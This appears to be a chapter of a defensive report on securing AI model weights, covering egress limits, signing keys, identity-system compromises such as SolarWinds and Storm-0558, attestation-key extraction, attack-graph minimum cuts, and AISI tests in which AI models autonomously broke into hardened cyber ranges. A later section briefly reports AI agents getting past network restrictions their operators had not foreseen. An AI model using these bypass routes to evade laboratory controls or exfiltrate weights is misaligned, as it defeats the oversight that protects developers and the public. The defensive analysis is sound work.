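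The limit can also fail if the attacker can change it. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandwidth limiter that the data company Snowflake uses to share its network fairly among customers. The limiter is accurate to within 2 percent, but it runs as software on the same computers that process customers' programs, which the designers treat as possibly compromised. A separate server rechecks where the traffic is going, and the paper describes no second check on the rate. This is reasonable for fairness, but if the limiter were protecting weights, an attacker who took over the computer could raise the limit.

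Greenblatt therefore suggested cables that physically can't carry data faster than a set rate, with several independent devices to count the data that passes. Thiergart and colleagues proposed a hardware limit for the same purpose. Neither measure stops someone who controls the server from running the model there without the laboratory's monitoring and sending out only the answers. Greenblatt considered this less harmful than theft but still a serious problem.

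Physical removal bypasses the limit. The 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier calculation would fit on a portable drive. Greenblatt imagined a data center with one entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between weight enclaves and require any transfer too large for the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may make training one model at several sites infeasible, since a laboratory might have to move drives between the sites every day. Each delivery bypasses the egress limit with the laboratory's approval, and the data on the drives may include the weights.

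In the example, permission to copy the weights to drives would create a second exit, so the outbound link alone would no longer be a cut. If controlling the drives cost 2, securing both exits would cost 8, more than the 7 for the weights server. Securing the identity system and the signing key would still close all known paths for 5, as long as nobody could copy the weights without going through one of them.

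Encryption helps because a thief then needs both the drive and its key. But if one administrator account can order the copy and release the key, a thief who takes over that account gets both.

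## Signing keys and privileged identity systems

A stolen administrator account is so useful to an attacker because other systems accept any login the identity system approves. Servers likewise run any program with the right signature. The example laboratory's minimum cut, which consists of the identity system and the signing key, depends on both kinds of trust.

### How login tokens and signed code work

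A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs files with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a file was signed with the private key and has not changed since. The signing key in the example is a private key.

An engineer who wants to use the weights server goes through five steps:

1. The engineer proves who they are to the identity system, perhaps with a password and a small hardware device.
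2. The identity system looks up the engineer's rights.
3. It issues and signs a token, a short file that names the engineer, the service the token is for and the time it expires.
4. The engineer's laptop sends the token to the weights server.
5. The server checks the signature, the issuer, the intended service and the expiry time, and lets the engineer in.

In many designs, the server doesn't contact the identity system in step 5. This makes logins faster, but a thief who has the token-signing key can forge a token that the server can't distinguish from a real one.

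Code signing works in a similar way:

1. A second engineer reviews the source code.
2. The build system turns it into a program.
3. A signing service calculates the program's fingerprint, a number that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it.
4. The weights server recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature before it runs the program.

The signature shows that someone with access to the key approved this exact program, not that the program is harmless. If malicious code gets in before step 3, the server will run it.

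Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard would extend the signed-code rule for weight enclaves to AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run the model. These chips would check signatures even on the small programs that perform individual calculations. The laboratory would have to test all code before signing it, so researchers could no longer type code into an enclave and see the result at once. Experiments that AI models write for themselves would run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments where code doesn't need a full human review.

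A machine can use attestation to prove which software it has loaded. As it starts, it records the software and signs the record with a key protected by its hardware. Another system can check the signed record before sending the machine anything sensitive, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

Many attack paths meet at these systems because companies centralize account management for convenience. If 50 servers each kept their own accounts for 200 employees, there could be 10,000 accounts, and an administrator would have to check all 50 servers whenever someone left. A central identity system needs only 200 accounts, but every attack that begins with a stolen login then leads to that system.

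### A control that is also a target

Securing the identity system closes two of the example laboratory's four paths. A thief who takes over the system gains administrator rights on every server that accepts its tokens, including the weights server. As more systems rely on it, securing it can close more paths, but a thief also gains more by taking it over.

The seven-asset graph doesn't show this danger because securing an asset in the graph means blocking every path through it. A real control, such as two-person approval, applies only to requests made through the normal process. The people who maintain the identity system usually have other ways in. For example, they may keep a recovery account in case a fault locks everyone out, and someone has to administer the device that stores the signing key.

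Suppose the team adds both accounts to the graph, at an illustrative cost of 1 each to secure. Whoever controls either account can get to the weights server without making an ordinary request:

- recovery account → weights server → outbound link
- key-storage administrator → weights server → outbound link

The controls on the identity system and the signing key still cost 5, but closing the new paths adds 2, for a total of 7. The outbound link, at 6, becomes the minimum cut. Two-person approval covers the identity system and the key together for 4, and securing the two accounts brings its total to 6 as well. If the team could extend approval to both accounts for 1 instead of 2, the total would fall to 5 and approval would again be the cheapest choice. Before buying two-person approval, the team should therefore find out who could still act without a second person's consent.

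Suppliers are harder to deal with because a laboratory can't secure another company's systems. The analyst can still draw the supplier as an asset and set its cost too high for the minimum cut to include it. If the supplier's updates can change the identity system, the cut must lie between the identity system and the outside world. In the example, that leaves only the weights server and the outbound link.

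### The SolarWinds intrusions (2020)

In 2020, intruders whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. The updates carried SolarWinds' valid signature, and thousands of customers installed them. The intruders also stole the keys that some of these customers' identity systems used to sign login tokens, then used the keys to forge tokens and read email stored in the cloud.

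The intruders got past code signing because the malicious code was already in the program when SolarWinds signed it. In the earlier sorting of RAND's attack vectors, tampered outside code had to pass the signing key, on the assumption that the code couldn't run without the laboratory's signature. But that requirement doesn't stop tampered code that the laboratory signs along with its own.

A customer's attack graph could have shown the first part of the route if it had included suppliers, with an arrow from SolarWinds' build system to the server that ran Orion. That arrow would have shown that a supplier's mistake could put an intruder deep inside the network. The token-signing key also needed its own node, with an arrow straight to the email service, because an intruder who forges tokens never logs in at the identity system, where passwords and second factors are checked.

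### The stolen Microsoft key (2023)

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged login tokens to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had forged the tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board, a US panel with members from government and industry, reported that investigators linked the group to China.

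That key was for consumer accounts and shouldn't have opened a government department's mail. But Microsoft had begun to publish the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place, without adequately updating the software that checked tokens to distinguish between the two kinds of key. Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, therefore accepted consumer signatures for business accounts. With the key and this flaw, the intruders could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

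Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer signing keys by hand but stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. The responsible teams received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

A graph based on Microsoft's design would have left out the most important arrow, from the consumer system to business email, because the consumer and business systems were supposed to be separate. Microsoft could have found it by testing whether the business email service accepted a consumer token. Even without that arrow, a graph that listed every active key would have included one from 2016 that still gave access to consumer accounts.

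How the thieves got the key is still unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and had not settled on an answer nine months after discovering the theft. In September 2023, it announced that the thieves had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It never found a crash dump containing the key, and it corrected the announcement six months later. Microsoft believes the theft was connected to a 2021 intrusion through the compromised device of an engineer at a company it had bought, but it has no direct evidence.

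It is not known how the thieves got the key, so we can't say which earlier control would have stopped them. Limiting what the key gave access to would have worked regardless of how they got it.

Forged tokens are also hard to notice. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for an extra log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for unusual entries. Few other victims, if any, had bought that log, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

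### The Entra ID actor tokens (2025)

Entra ID is Microsoft's cloud identity system for organizations. *One Token to rule them all* describes how the security researcher dirkjanm found a way, in July 2025, to impersonate any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any organization that used Entra ID. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for a user when they contacted one another. An older interface to Entra ID did not properly check which organization these tokens came from, so a token from the researcher's test account also worked in other organizations.

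MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public catalog, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after the report and found no sign of abuse in its own records. Its customers could do little to check for themselves, because reading information through that interface would have left no trace in their logs. Changes were usually logged, but as if a legitimate administrator had made them.

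No customer could have closed this path by changing a setting, because the tokens bypassed customers' access policies and nobody could revoke one during the 24 hours it was valid. Although customers couldn't have drawn the exact route beforehand, since it depended on a token that Microsoft hadn't documented, they could have drawn Microsoft as an asset with an arrow to their identity system. A laboratory that did this would have seen that it needed a control near the weights that didn't rely on Entra ID.

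### Attestation keys taken from processors (2025)

Many server processors offer trusted execution environments, protected areas meant to keep data secret even from someone who controls the rest of the machine's software. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, their purpose is to reduce how much users must trust remote computers. Users rely on attestation to confirm that the protection is in place.

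In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors with Intel's trusted status. They needed physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in October, weeks after two other attacks were released.

With an extracted key, the researchers could sign false reports for software that had no protection. They also presented an attestation from Nvidia's AI chips in another computer as if it came from their own. Users would have believed their data was inside a protected environment when it was not.

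Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside the scope of these products. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update. They also extracted secret keys from software running in the protected environment of AMD's newest server processors.

For some laboratories, a diagram of this attack should start outside the data center. One extracted key can be used to vouch for any machine, so the attacker could buy a server of the same kind and extract its key at home. If the laboratory's systems accept reports from every genuine Intel processor, guards at its buildings can't block this path. The attacker would still have to obtain the encrypted weights and contact the system that releases the decryption key.

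### Limiting what a stolen key can do

A laboratory can store a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs internally so that the key doesn't have to leave it. A thief who takes over a connected server may be able to request signatures, but loses that ability when the laboratory regains control of the server. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends such isolated storage, but recognizes that traditional modules may not be practical at the scale of some cloud services. Thiergart and colleagues would put a similar store inside each AI accelerator, where the host computer can't reach it.

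Frequent replacement shortens the time a stolen key is useful. A key stolen at a random point in a 30-day life will work for 15 more days on average, compared with three and a half years for a key that stays valid for seven years, as the 2016 key did. Frequent replacement also makes an egress limit more effective. In the earlier illustration, a thief needed 200 days to copy the weights over the outbound link. A thief who relied on forged tokens throughout would need at least seven monthly keys, unless they used the first to create an account that kept working after the key was replaced. Replacing keys by hand can cause an outage, as it did at Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends automatic replacement, for example monthly, with monitoring.

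Using separate keys for separate purposes reduces the number of systems that one stolen key exposes. The example laboratory could use one key for login tokens, another for ordinary research software and a third for programs on the weights server. It would then have more keys to store and replace, and the separation would work only if each system rejected signatures from the wrong key. Microsoft had separate consumer and business keys, but its email service did not enforce the separation. Separate keys probably did help limit the actor token attack, which dirkjanm thought was unlikely to cross from Microsoft's public cloud into its national clouds, which have their own signing keys.

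The Cyber Safety Review Board found further protections at Microsoft's competitors, each with limits:

| Protection | What it prevents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recording each token when it is issued | Use of forged tokens, which have no record | Doesn't work for outside services that rely on the provider's identity system |
| Tying a token to one request or session | Reuse of a stolen token | A thief with the signing key may be able to make a new token |
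| Adding secret data to genuine tokens | Unnoticed use of crude forgeries | A careful forger may find and copy the data |
| Using the same checking software everywhere | Differences in how strictly services check tokens | One error affects every service |

The limits in the second and fourth rows follow from how the protections work, and the board noted the other two. After attacks on its systems in 2009, Google redesigned them to rely on recorded tokens as far as possible. Recording would have stopped the 2023 forgeries, because Microsoft's identity system had not issued the forged tokens and would have had no record of them.

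### Two-person approval

Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorize sensitive actions involving the weights or the keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one would have to be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. The laboratory could enforce the rule with approval software or by dividing a secret between the two people so that neither could use it alone. Their draft builds on a US government catalog of security controls, which suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder and warns that waiting for a second person could be dangerous in an emergency.

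An emergency account that one person can use avoids delay but creates another path around the control. The laboratory has to protect that account as strictly as the system it bypasses.

Approval also loses its value if both people confirm requests through the same identity system. A thief who compromises that system can issue tokens in both names and approve their own request. Each approver therefore needs a separate way to confirm requests, such as a device holding a key that the identity system doesn't control. Even then, approval can't stop a thief who already has a signing key, because they can forge tokens without submitting a request.

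There is little public evidence of what laboratories do. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its security measures listed two-person authorization for access to model weights and limits on which programs could run on employees' computers. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI advised on the SL5 draft and are named in its acknowledgments, but this doesn't commit either company to its requirements.

### Releasing decryption keys only to verified machines

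If a laboratory stores its weights encrypted, it can use attestation to decide which machines may decrypt them:

1. A server starts and sends a signed report on its hardware and software to a key-release service.
2. The service checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved configurations.
3. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the approved chip can read.
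4. The chip decrypts the weights internally, where the server's other software can't see them.

The key-release service is now a target too, so its administrators, backups and list of approved machines belong in the graph.

The research on extracted attestation keys affects step 2. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users either check that a processor is in a secure location or accept only specific processors known to be in one. A laboratory that owns its servers could keep a list of accepted processors fairly easily, although it would have to update the list whenever a processor failed. It would still have to keep intruders away from the listed machines.

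Current AI chips don't fully meet the SL5 draft's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the trusted execution environment of the server's main processor. Chuang and colleagues broke this kind of environment. The draft requires accelerators that enforce these protections themselves and resist physical tampering. Chip designers need years to add such features, and the draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

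The chip manufacturer would also hold a powerful signing key, because under the draft an accelerator would accept only firmware (its built-in control software) that its manufacturer had signed. A thief who stole this key could replace the firmware and turn off the other protections, and someone who altered the chip in the factory could bypass them all. The laboratory would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, but the sample might miss the altered ones. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the manufacturer to the weights that doesn't pass through the laboratory's own signing key.

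### Approved operations in harmful combinations

Requiring signatures on all code doesn't prevent every misuse of it. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually authorized operations to extract data. One approved operation might copy numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second might prepare results to leave the chip. Both are necessary for normal work, but an intruder who controls the server might run them in an order that sends out the weights.

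Reviewers can't test every possible order, because 50 approved operations can form 312.5 million sequences of five. The draft describes two ways to reduce the problem. The chip's firmware could refuse any sequence that the laboratory had not approved, or engineers could merge small operations into larger units and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. Replacing the 50 operations with five units would leave only 3,125 sequences of five to check. Merging operations doesn't require a chip maker's help but may make the software harder to write.

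In the example laboratory, an intruder who took over the weights server through a software flaw could try such an attack without a new signature or an administrator role, so the minimum cut wouldn't stop it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either defense is feasible for the work a laboratory must do with its weights, such as training models and answering queries.

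## Unmodeled paths and the accuracy of attack graphs

The example laboratory's minimum cut, the identity system and the signing key, doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the weights server through a software flaw. This route is an unmodeled path, meaning that it exists in reality but is missing from the attack graph. The proof that the cut closes every path is still correct, but it covers only the paths in the graph.

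### What an exhaustive graph covers

Jha and colleagues proved that the attack graphs their software generates are "exhaustive" relative to the network model the analyst supplies. This model, M, lists the network's possible states and the steps between them. The analyst also states a safety property p, such as "the intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine". Their lemma is that a sequence of steps in M violates p if and only if it is an attack path in the graph.

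The proof follows from how the software builds the graph. It keeps every state that the intruder can reach from the start and from which the intruder can reach the goal, along with every step between two such states. All the states on a successful path meet both conditions, so the whole path stays in the graph. The software adds no steps that are not in M, so every attack path in the graph is also possible in M.

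Both halves of the lemma refer to M, not to the real network. Jha and colleagues described each of the two machines in their test network with six yes-or-no facts, such as whether it ran a file-transfer service, and gave the intruder four attacks. If the database also accepted a default password, none of the six facts would record this and none of the four attacks would use it, so the software would produce the same graph. The lemma would still be true even though the intruder could log in with the password.

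An analyst can add the default password to M only after thinking of it. The same limit applies to a graph drawn by hand, which no lemma supports.

Graphs can also contain paths that don't exist. *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022) cites a warning that automatic generators may create unrealistic paths, for example by simplifying how applications on different machines interact. Adding a false path is usually less harmful than omitting a real one. If the analyst wrongly drew an arrow from the laptop straight to the weights server, the outbound link would become the cheapest cut, and the laboratory would spend 6 instead of 5. If the analyst left out a real arrow, an attacker could use that path to steal the weights.

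### Two missing routes in the example laboratory

Suppose the laboratory's security team has overlooked two routes:

- outside attacker → weights server → outbound link
- stored copy → technician → outside world

On the first route, the attacker exploits a flaw in the program that reads customers' queries on the weights server. On the second, a technician walks out with a drive holding a backup of the weights. The table gives the effect on four possible purchases, again with illustrative costs.

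| What the team bought | Cost | Flaw in the weights server | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | 4 | Open | Open |
| Identity system, signing key | 5 | Open | Open |
| Outbound link | 6 | Closed | Open |
| Weights server | 7 | Closed, if the control covers this flaw | Open |

If securing the stored copy costs 3, the cheapest cut in the corrected graph is the outbound link and the stored copy, for a total of 9. A team that had already secured the link would need to spend only 3 more. A team that had started with the identity system and the signing key would still have to secure both the link and the stored copy, bringing its total to 14. That is 5 more than the first team's total, even though its initial choice cost 1 less.

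The two omissions also differ in how a team might discover them. The server flaw is a missing arrow between points the analyst already knows about. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) models unknown flaws this way, giving the attacker the defender's graph plus an extra connection that only the attacker can see. Testing every pair of known assets might reveal such a connection, but it wouldn't reveal the stored copy, because the copy isn't on the list of assets.

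### The chance that a cut has no bypass

A formula shows why the position of a cut matters when the graph is incomplete. Suppose a cut leaves *a* assets outside, including the attacker's own computer, and *b* assets inside with the weights. Assume that the controls on the cut work, and that the attacker can take over every outside asset and reach the weights from any inside one. A single hidden route from an outside asset to an inside one then bypasses the cut.

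There are a × b pairs in which such a route could exist. If each pair hides one with probability q, independently of the others, a given pair is free of hidden routes with probability 1 − q. For the cut to hold, all the pairs must be free of them:

chance that the cut holds = (1 − q)^(ab)

An illustrative network has 50 assets, not counting the members of the cut, and a q of one in 1,000. A cut with 40 assets outside and 10 inside has 400 pairs and holds with a probability of 67 percent. A cut closer to the weights, with 48 assets outside and 2 inside, has 96 pairs and holds with a probability of 91 percent. To raise the first cut's probability from 67 to 95 percent, the laboratory would have to reduce q to about one in 7,800.

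The formula gives the same 91 percent for a cut with 2 assets outside and 48 inside. That figure is hard to believe, because every supplier, every employee's home network and every computer the attacker owns is outside an outer wall. The assets inside a small weight enclave are much easier to count.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption. If many machines run the same program, one flaw may open dozens of pairs at once. Hidden routes then cluster, so for the same average q, the cut holds more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a single flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing would open all 400 pairs, and the cut would hold 99.9 percent of the time.

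But more importantly, the formula understates the defender's risk because it treats hidden routes as randomly scattered, whereas attackers search for them. An attacker who can't get through the identity system will study what lies behind it, start with the likeliest weak points and, when a technique works on one machine, try it on every similar one. Attackers may also create a route, for instance by bribing someone. So q depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and a more skilled or patient attacker raises it for all the pairs at once. A laboratory that estimated q from the gaps its staff had happened to notice would probably set it too low.

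### Counting unknown flaws

In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) count how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach the target, rather than estimating q. They treat a larger number as safer. Such flaws are called zero-days because the software's maker has had no days to fix them.

The paper's example has two machines behind a firewall that blocks outside connections to machine 2. Both machines run SSH, a remote-login service, and machine 1 also runs a web server. None of this software has a known flaw, so the network would appear secure in both a vulnerability scan and an ordinary attack graph. But if anyone can contact SSH on machine 1, an attacker can reach machine 2 with one unknown flaw in SSH, by using it on machine 1 and then, from there, on machine 2. If machine 1 accepts SSH connections only from approved addresses, the attacker needs two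 different flaws. This restriction makes the network safer, but neither the scan nor the ordinary graph gives the administrator a reason to add it.

A laboratory that relies on one cut can't score above 1, because a single unknown flaw in any of the cut's controls reopens a path whose other steps the attacker already knows how to take. Two separate cuts could raise the score.

Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues write in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that computing the exact number is intractable and that the method assumes the analyst already has a complete attack graph. Wang and colleagues' model also covers only services reachable over a network and the security software that guards them, so it leaves out the technician with the drive, who would need no software flaw.

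### A test against human attackers

This leaves open how much a typical attack graph misses. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared the predictions of MulVAL, introduced in the first section, with what human attackers achieved. They knew of no earlier study that did this.

The test network had 199 monitored machines in eight fictitious organizations. Scripts imitated the employees, opening every attachment and clicking every link. Sommestad and Sandström scanned the machines with Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner, and entered the results and a map of the network into MulVAL. MulVAL computed which machines an attacker from the internet could gain administrator rights on. It found 495,360 attack paths.

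Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish Armed Forces, attacked the eight networks over two days in November 2012. They used only publicly available tools and known exploits. Their task was to find secret keys hidden in the networks, and they took control of 40 machines while searching.

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
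| Attacker can gain administrator rights | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Attacker cannot | 119 | 34 | 29% |

Machines that MulVAL classified as safe were more than three times as likely to be compromised as those it classified as vulnerable. Using its predictions to choose 80 machines to protect would have covered 6 of the 40 that were compromised, compared with an average of 16 if the 80 had been chosen at random.

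Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 missed machines to two causes. In every case, the attackers used a flaw that the scanner had not reported. Earlier research had found that scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network. When they added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still predicted only 7 of the 34. It modeled a remote attack as giving the intruder an ordinary user's rights, while these attacks gave administrator rights at once. After they corrected this too, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers, although they write in their conclusion that it predicted all but one.

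They could also have counted every machine on which an attacker could run a program with any rights at all. With the missing flaws added, that count would have included all 40, but also the vast majority of the machines that survived, so a team couldn't have used it to set priorities.

The test has several limits. The machines were far more vulnerable than those of a normal company, and some had gone without updates for a decade. Sommestad and Sandström reply that old, well-known flaws should have been easier for MulVAL to handle. They tested only one tool with one scanner, though they expect similar tools to have the same weaknesses. A machine that was not taken over in two days may still have been vulnerable, so some of the 74 apparent false alarms could have been correct. A single Windows flaw accounted for 24 of the 40 takeovers. If the scanner had detected that flaw and MulVAL had interpreted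 it correctly, the result would have been very different.

The test also covered only predictions about individual machines, not whether a cut calculated from the graph would have kept the attackers away from a particular target. Still, the graph missed most of the attackers' successes even though they used no zero-days. State-backed thieves would have more time and could use flaws that aren't in any scanner's database.

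### Tests since then

*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) compares automatically generated graphs with lists of known flaws in practice targets. The graphs most often missed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page. They missed it in six tasks, ways around a login check in four, and ways to read files outside the permitted folder in three. In these cases, the rules that turn a code scanner's findings into attack steps didn't produce enough evidence to build a path.

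*The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a simulator based on attack graphs and states that its predictions weren't tested against real attacks. That would require an attacker that behaves the same way in the simulator and on the real test network, and building one is hard. The paper did check one assumption, that false alarms are spread evenly across machines and attack steps, and found it wrong.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes simulations in which a defender chooses points in the graph to inspect. Both defensive strategies did worse when the defender could inspect only a random 75 percent of the points while the attacker could use them all. The defender would probably do worse still if the missing quarter were points the attacker had sought out.

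Expert judgment is not an obvious replacement for scanners. In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) asked fifteen participants in a cyber defense exercise to estimate the chance of success for eight kinds of attack. The exercise provided real outcomes for only one of the eight, and the experts' estimates for that one were fairly inaccurate. Giving more weight to the more expert participants seemed to improve accuracy.

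A laboratory could instead attack its own network and add any routes it finds to the graph. Which routes it finds depends heavily on the person or program searching. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four automated attack programs for six hours at a time on the same network of 56 machines, starting each program with a foothold on one machine.

| Program | Machines discovered | Machines taken over |
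|---|---|---|
| Lore | 100% | 97% |
| Caldera | 27% | 7% |
| Infection Monkey | 23% | 0% |
| Deep Exploit | 0% | 0% |

The 97 percent figure may overstate Lore's performance, because Holm and Helgeson's agency developed it and the machines had no antivirus software. But a team that had used only Infection Monkey would have found no way to take over another machine, even though nearly all the machines in the network were open to attack. A failed search limits q only for attackers no better than the searcher.

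### AI systems that find new routes

In 2026, AI models became much better at searching for attack paths. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. According to AISI, a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's finding that the model could "discover and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously", work that would take professionals days.

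The Last Ones was weakly defended, but the designers of the institute's next major test secured the network and deliberately planted no route through it, so that test bears more directly on unmodeled paths. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the range in every completed run, by paths the designers had not placed there. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

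The range took five months to design, build and secure (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). At that price, an attacker with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could pay for five runs.

That comparison ignores some large obstacles. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' standard password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or could evade a capable security team. But the agency also thought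 the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

The designers also created an unmodeled path by mistake. An error in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could contact protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines, as Help Net Security explains. This happened even though a security company had helped build the range and a government agency had helped review its design.

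Outside such ranges, AI agents being tested in 2026 got past network restrictions by routes their operators had not foreseen. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that one of these agents found new software flaws on its own.

In the bypass formula, q is the chance that a hidden route exists multiplied by the chance that the attacker finds it. Suppose 1 percent of pairs have a hidden route and a human team finds one route in ten, which gives the earlier q of 0.001. If AI systems find half of the routes, q rises to 0.005. If the defender first uses similar systems to find and close four out of five hidden routes, q falls back to 0.001.

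| Situation | q | 40 outside, 10 inside | 48 outside, 2 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds one route in ten | 0.001 | 67% | 91% |
| Attacker finds one in two | 0.005 | 13% | 62% |
| Same, after the defender has closed four in five | 0.001 | 67% | 91% |

The last row could be too pessimistic if both sides use the same model, since the defender would tend to close the routes the attacker was going to find. But an attacker with a newer model may find many more. A laboratory that had tested the Zero Energy range with GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no complete route, but both newer models would have broken in. Any estimate of q therefore goes out of date when a more capable model appears, even if nothing in the laboratory has changed.

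### Why an inaccurate graph can still be useful

An attack graph can help a team choose between controls without predicting every intrusion. It has to show correctly which paths share an asset, but it can be wrong about much else. As a small check, suppose the analyst forgets one of the ten arrows in the example laboratory's graph, calculates the cheapest cut in the incomplete graph, and buys it.

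| Forgotten arrows | What the team buys | Real paths closed |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 4 | Identity system and signing key | 4 of 4 |
| Any of 2 | Identity system only | 2 of 4 |
| 1 | Signing key only | 2 of 4 |
| Either of 2 | Vendor account and signing key | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | Nothing, because the graph has no path left | 0 of 4 |

In seven of the ten cases, the team spends all its money on members of the true minimum cut, although in three of those it buys only half of the cut. In two more, it buys the same things as a team that started with the cheapest assets. In the remaining case, the graph implies that nobody can take anything out of the laboratory, an error the team would surely notice. The incomplete graph therefore usually points to the right controls, but in six of the ten cases it wrongly shows every path as closed. These results support using the graph to decide what to buy first,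 but they are a reason to distrust a claim that the work is finished.

The Swedish test is the strongest evidence against this defense, since MulVAL's predictions about machines were worse than chance. But those predictions depended on a scanner's list of software flaws. Much of the graph for a laboratory protecting model weights would instead record who may grant administrator rights, which servers accept which signatures, and where copies of the weights are. The laboratory can check these facts directly, without knowing about every flaw in every program. It can still get them wrong, as Microsoft did when its email service accepted the wrong kind of key.

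Sommestad and Sandström advise lower expectations for attack graphs as a prediction tool, but allow that they may become useful in practice. They didn't test whether a graph ranks controls better than a list does. The Heat-ray comparison came closer to testing this, but it measured each method's success on the recorded graph, so it couldn't reveal routes missing from the records.

A fair trial of minimum-cut analysis would use several copies of a realistic network that contains something worth stealing. One team would spend a fixed budget protecting the first copy according to a minimum cut, and another would spend the same amount on the second by working down a list such as RAND's benchmarks. A third copy would receive controls chosen at random. Attackers who didn't know how each copy was protected would then try to steal the target by any route they could find. Someone other than the defenders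 would have to build the network, so that it contained routes the defenders hadn't put there. Minimum-cut analysis would pass if thefts were clearly rarer on the first copy, across several networks and kinds of attacker.

Until recently, such a trial would have needed months of skilled labor. A hundred automated attacks would cost about $17,000 at the Zero Energy price of $168 a run. Human attackers should also take part, because AI agents won't try attacks such as bribing a technician if the simulation doesn't include technicians.

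The organizers could use the same trial to estimate q if they recorded every successful route that was missing from the graph and whether it avoided the cut, but they would need a lot of data. Suppose attackers thoroughly test all 400 pairs in one network and find no bypass. If q were 0.0075, they would still find nothing about 5 percent of the time, so with 95 percent confidence this result rules out only values above about 0.0075, which is more than seven times the 0.001 in the example. To rule out anything above 0.001 with the same confidence, they would have to test about 3,000 pairs, or roughly eight networks of that size, and find no bypass.

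## One strong cut or several weaker ones

A security team that doubts its attack graph can put all its money into making the controls at one cut as strong as possible, or it can spend part of the money on a second cut, so that a thief who gets past one still faces the other. Concentrating the money is the better choice in several mathematical models, but they assume that the defender knows every path.

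### Cut-The-Rope

Cut-The-Rope is a game between a defender who inspects a network from time to time and an intruder who is already somewhere inside it. Later studies have used it to plan defenses for robots and to estimate the risk from unknown flaws, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2026). *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* sets out these rules:

- The defender doesn't know where the intruder is, so the game places an imaginary intruder at every asset, each moving toward the target.
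- On each visit, the defender checks one asset, for example by changing its passwords or removing malicious software. Any intruder who still has to pass that asset falls back to an earlier position.
- Between visits, the intruder takes a random number of steps. If the intruder makes two attempts a day and the defender visits once a week, the average is 14.
- The defender chooses how often to check each asset, aiming to minimize the chance that the intruder reaches the target before the next visit.

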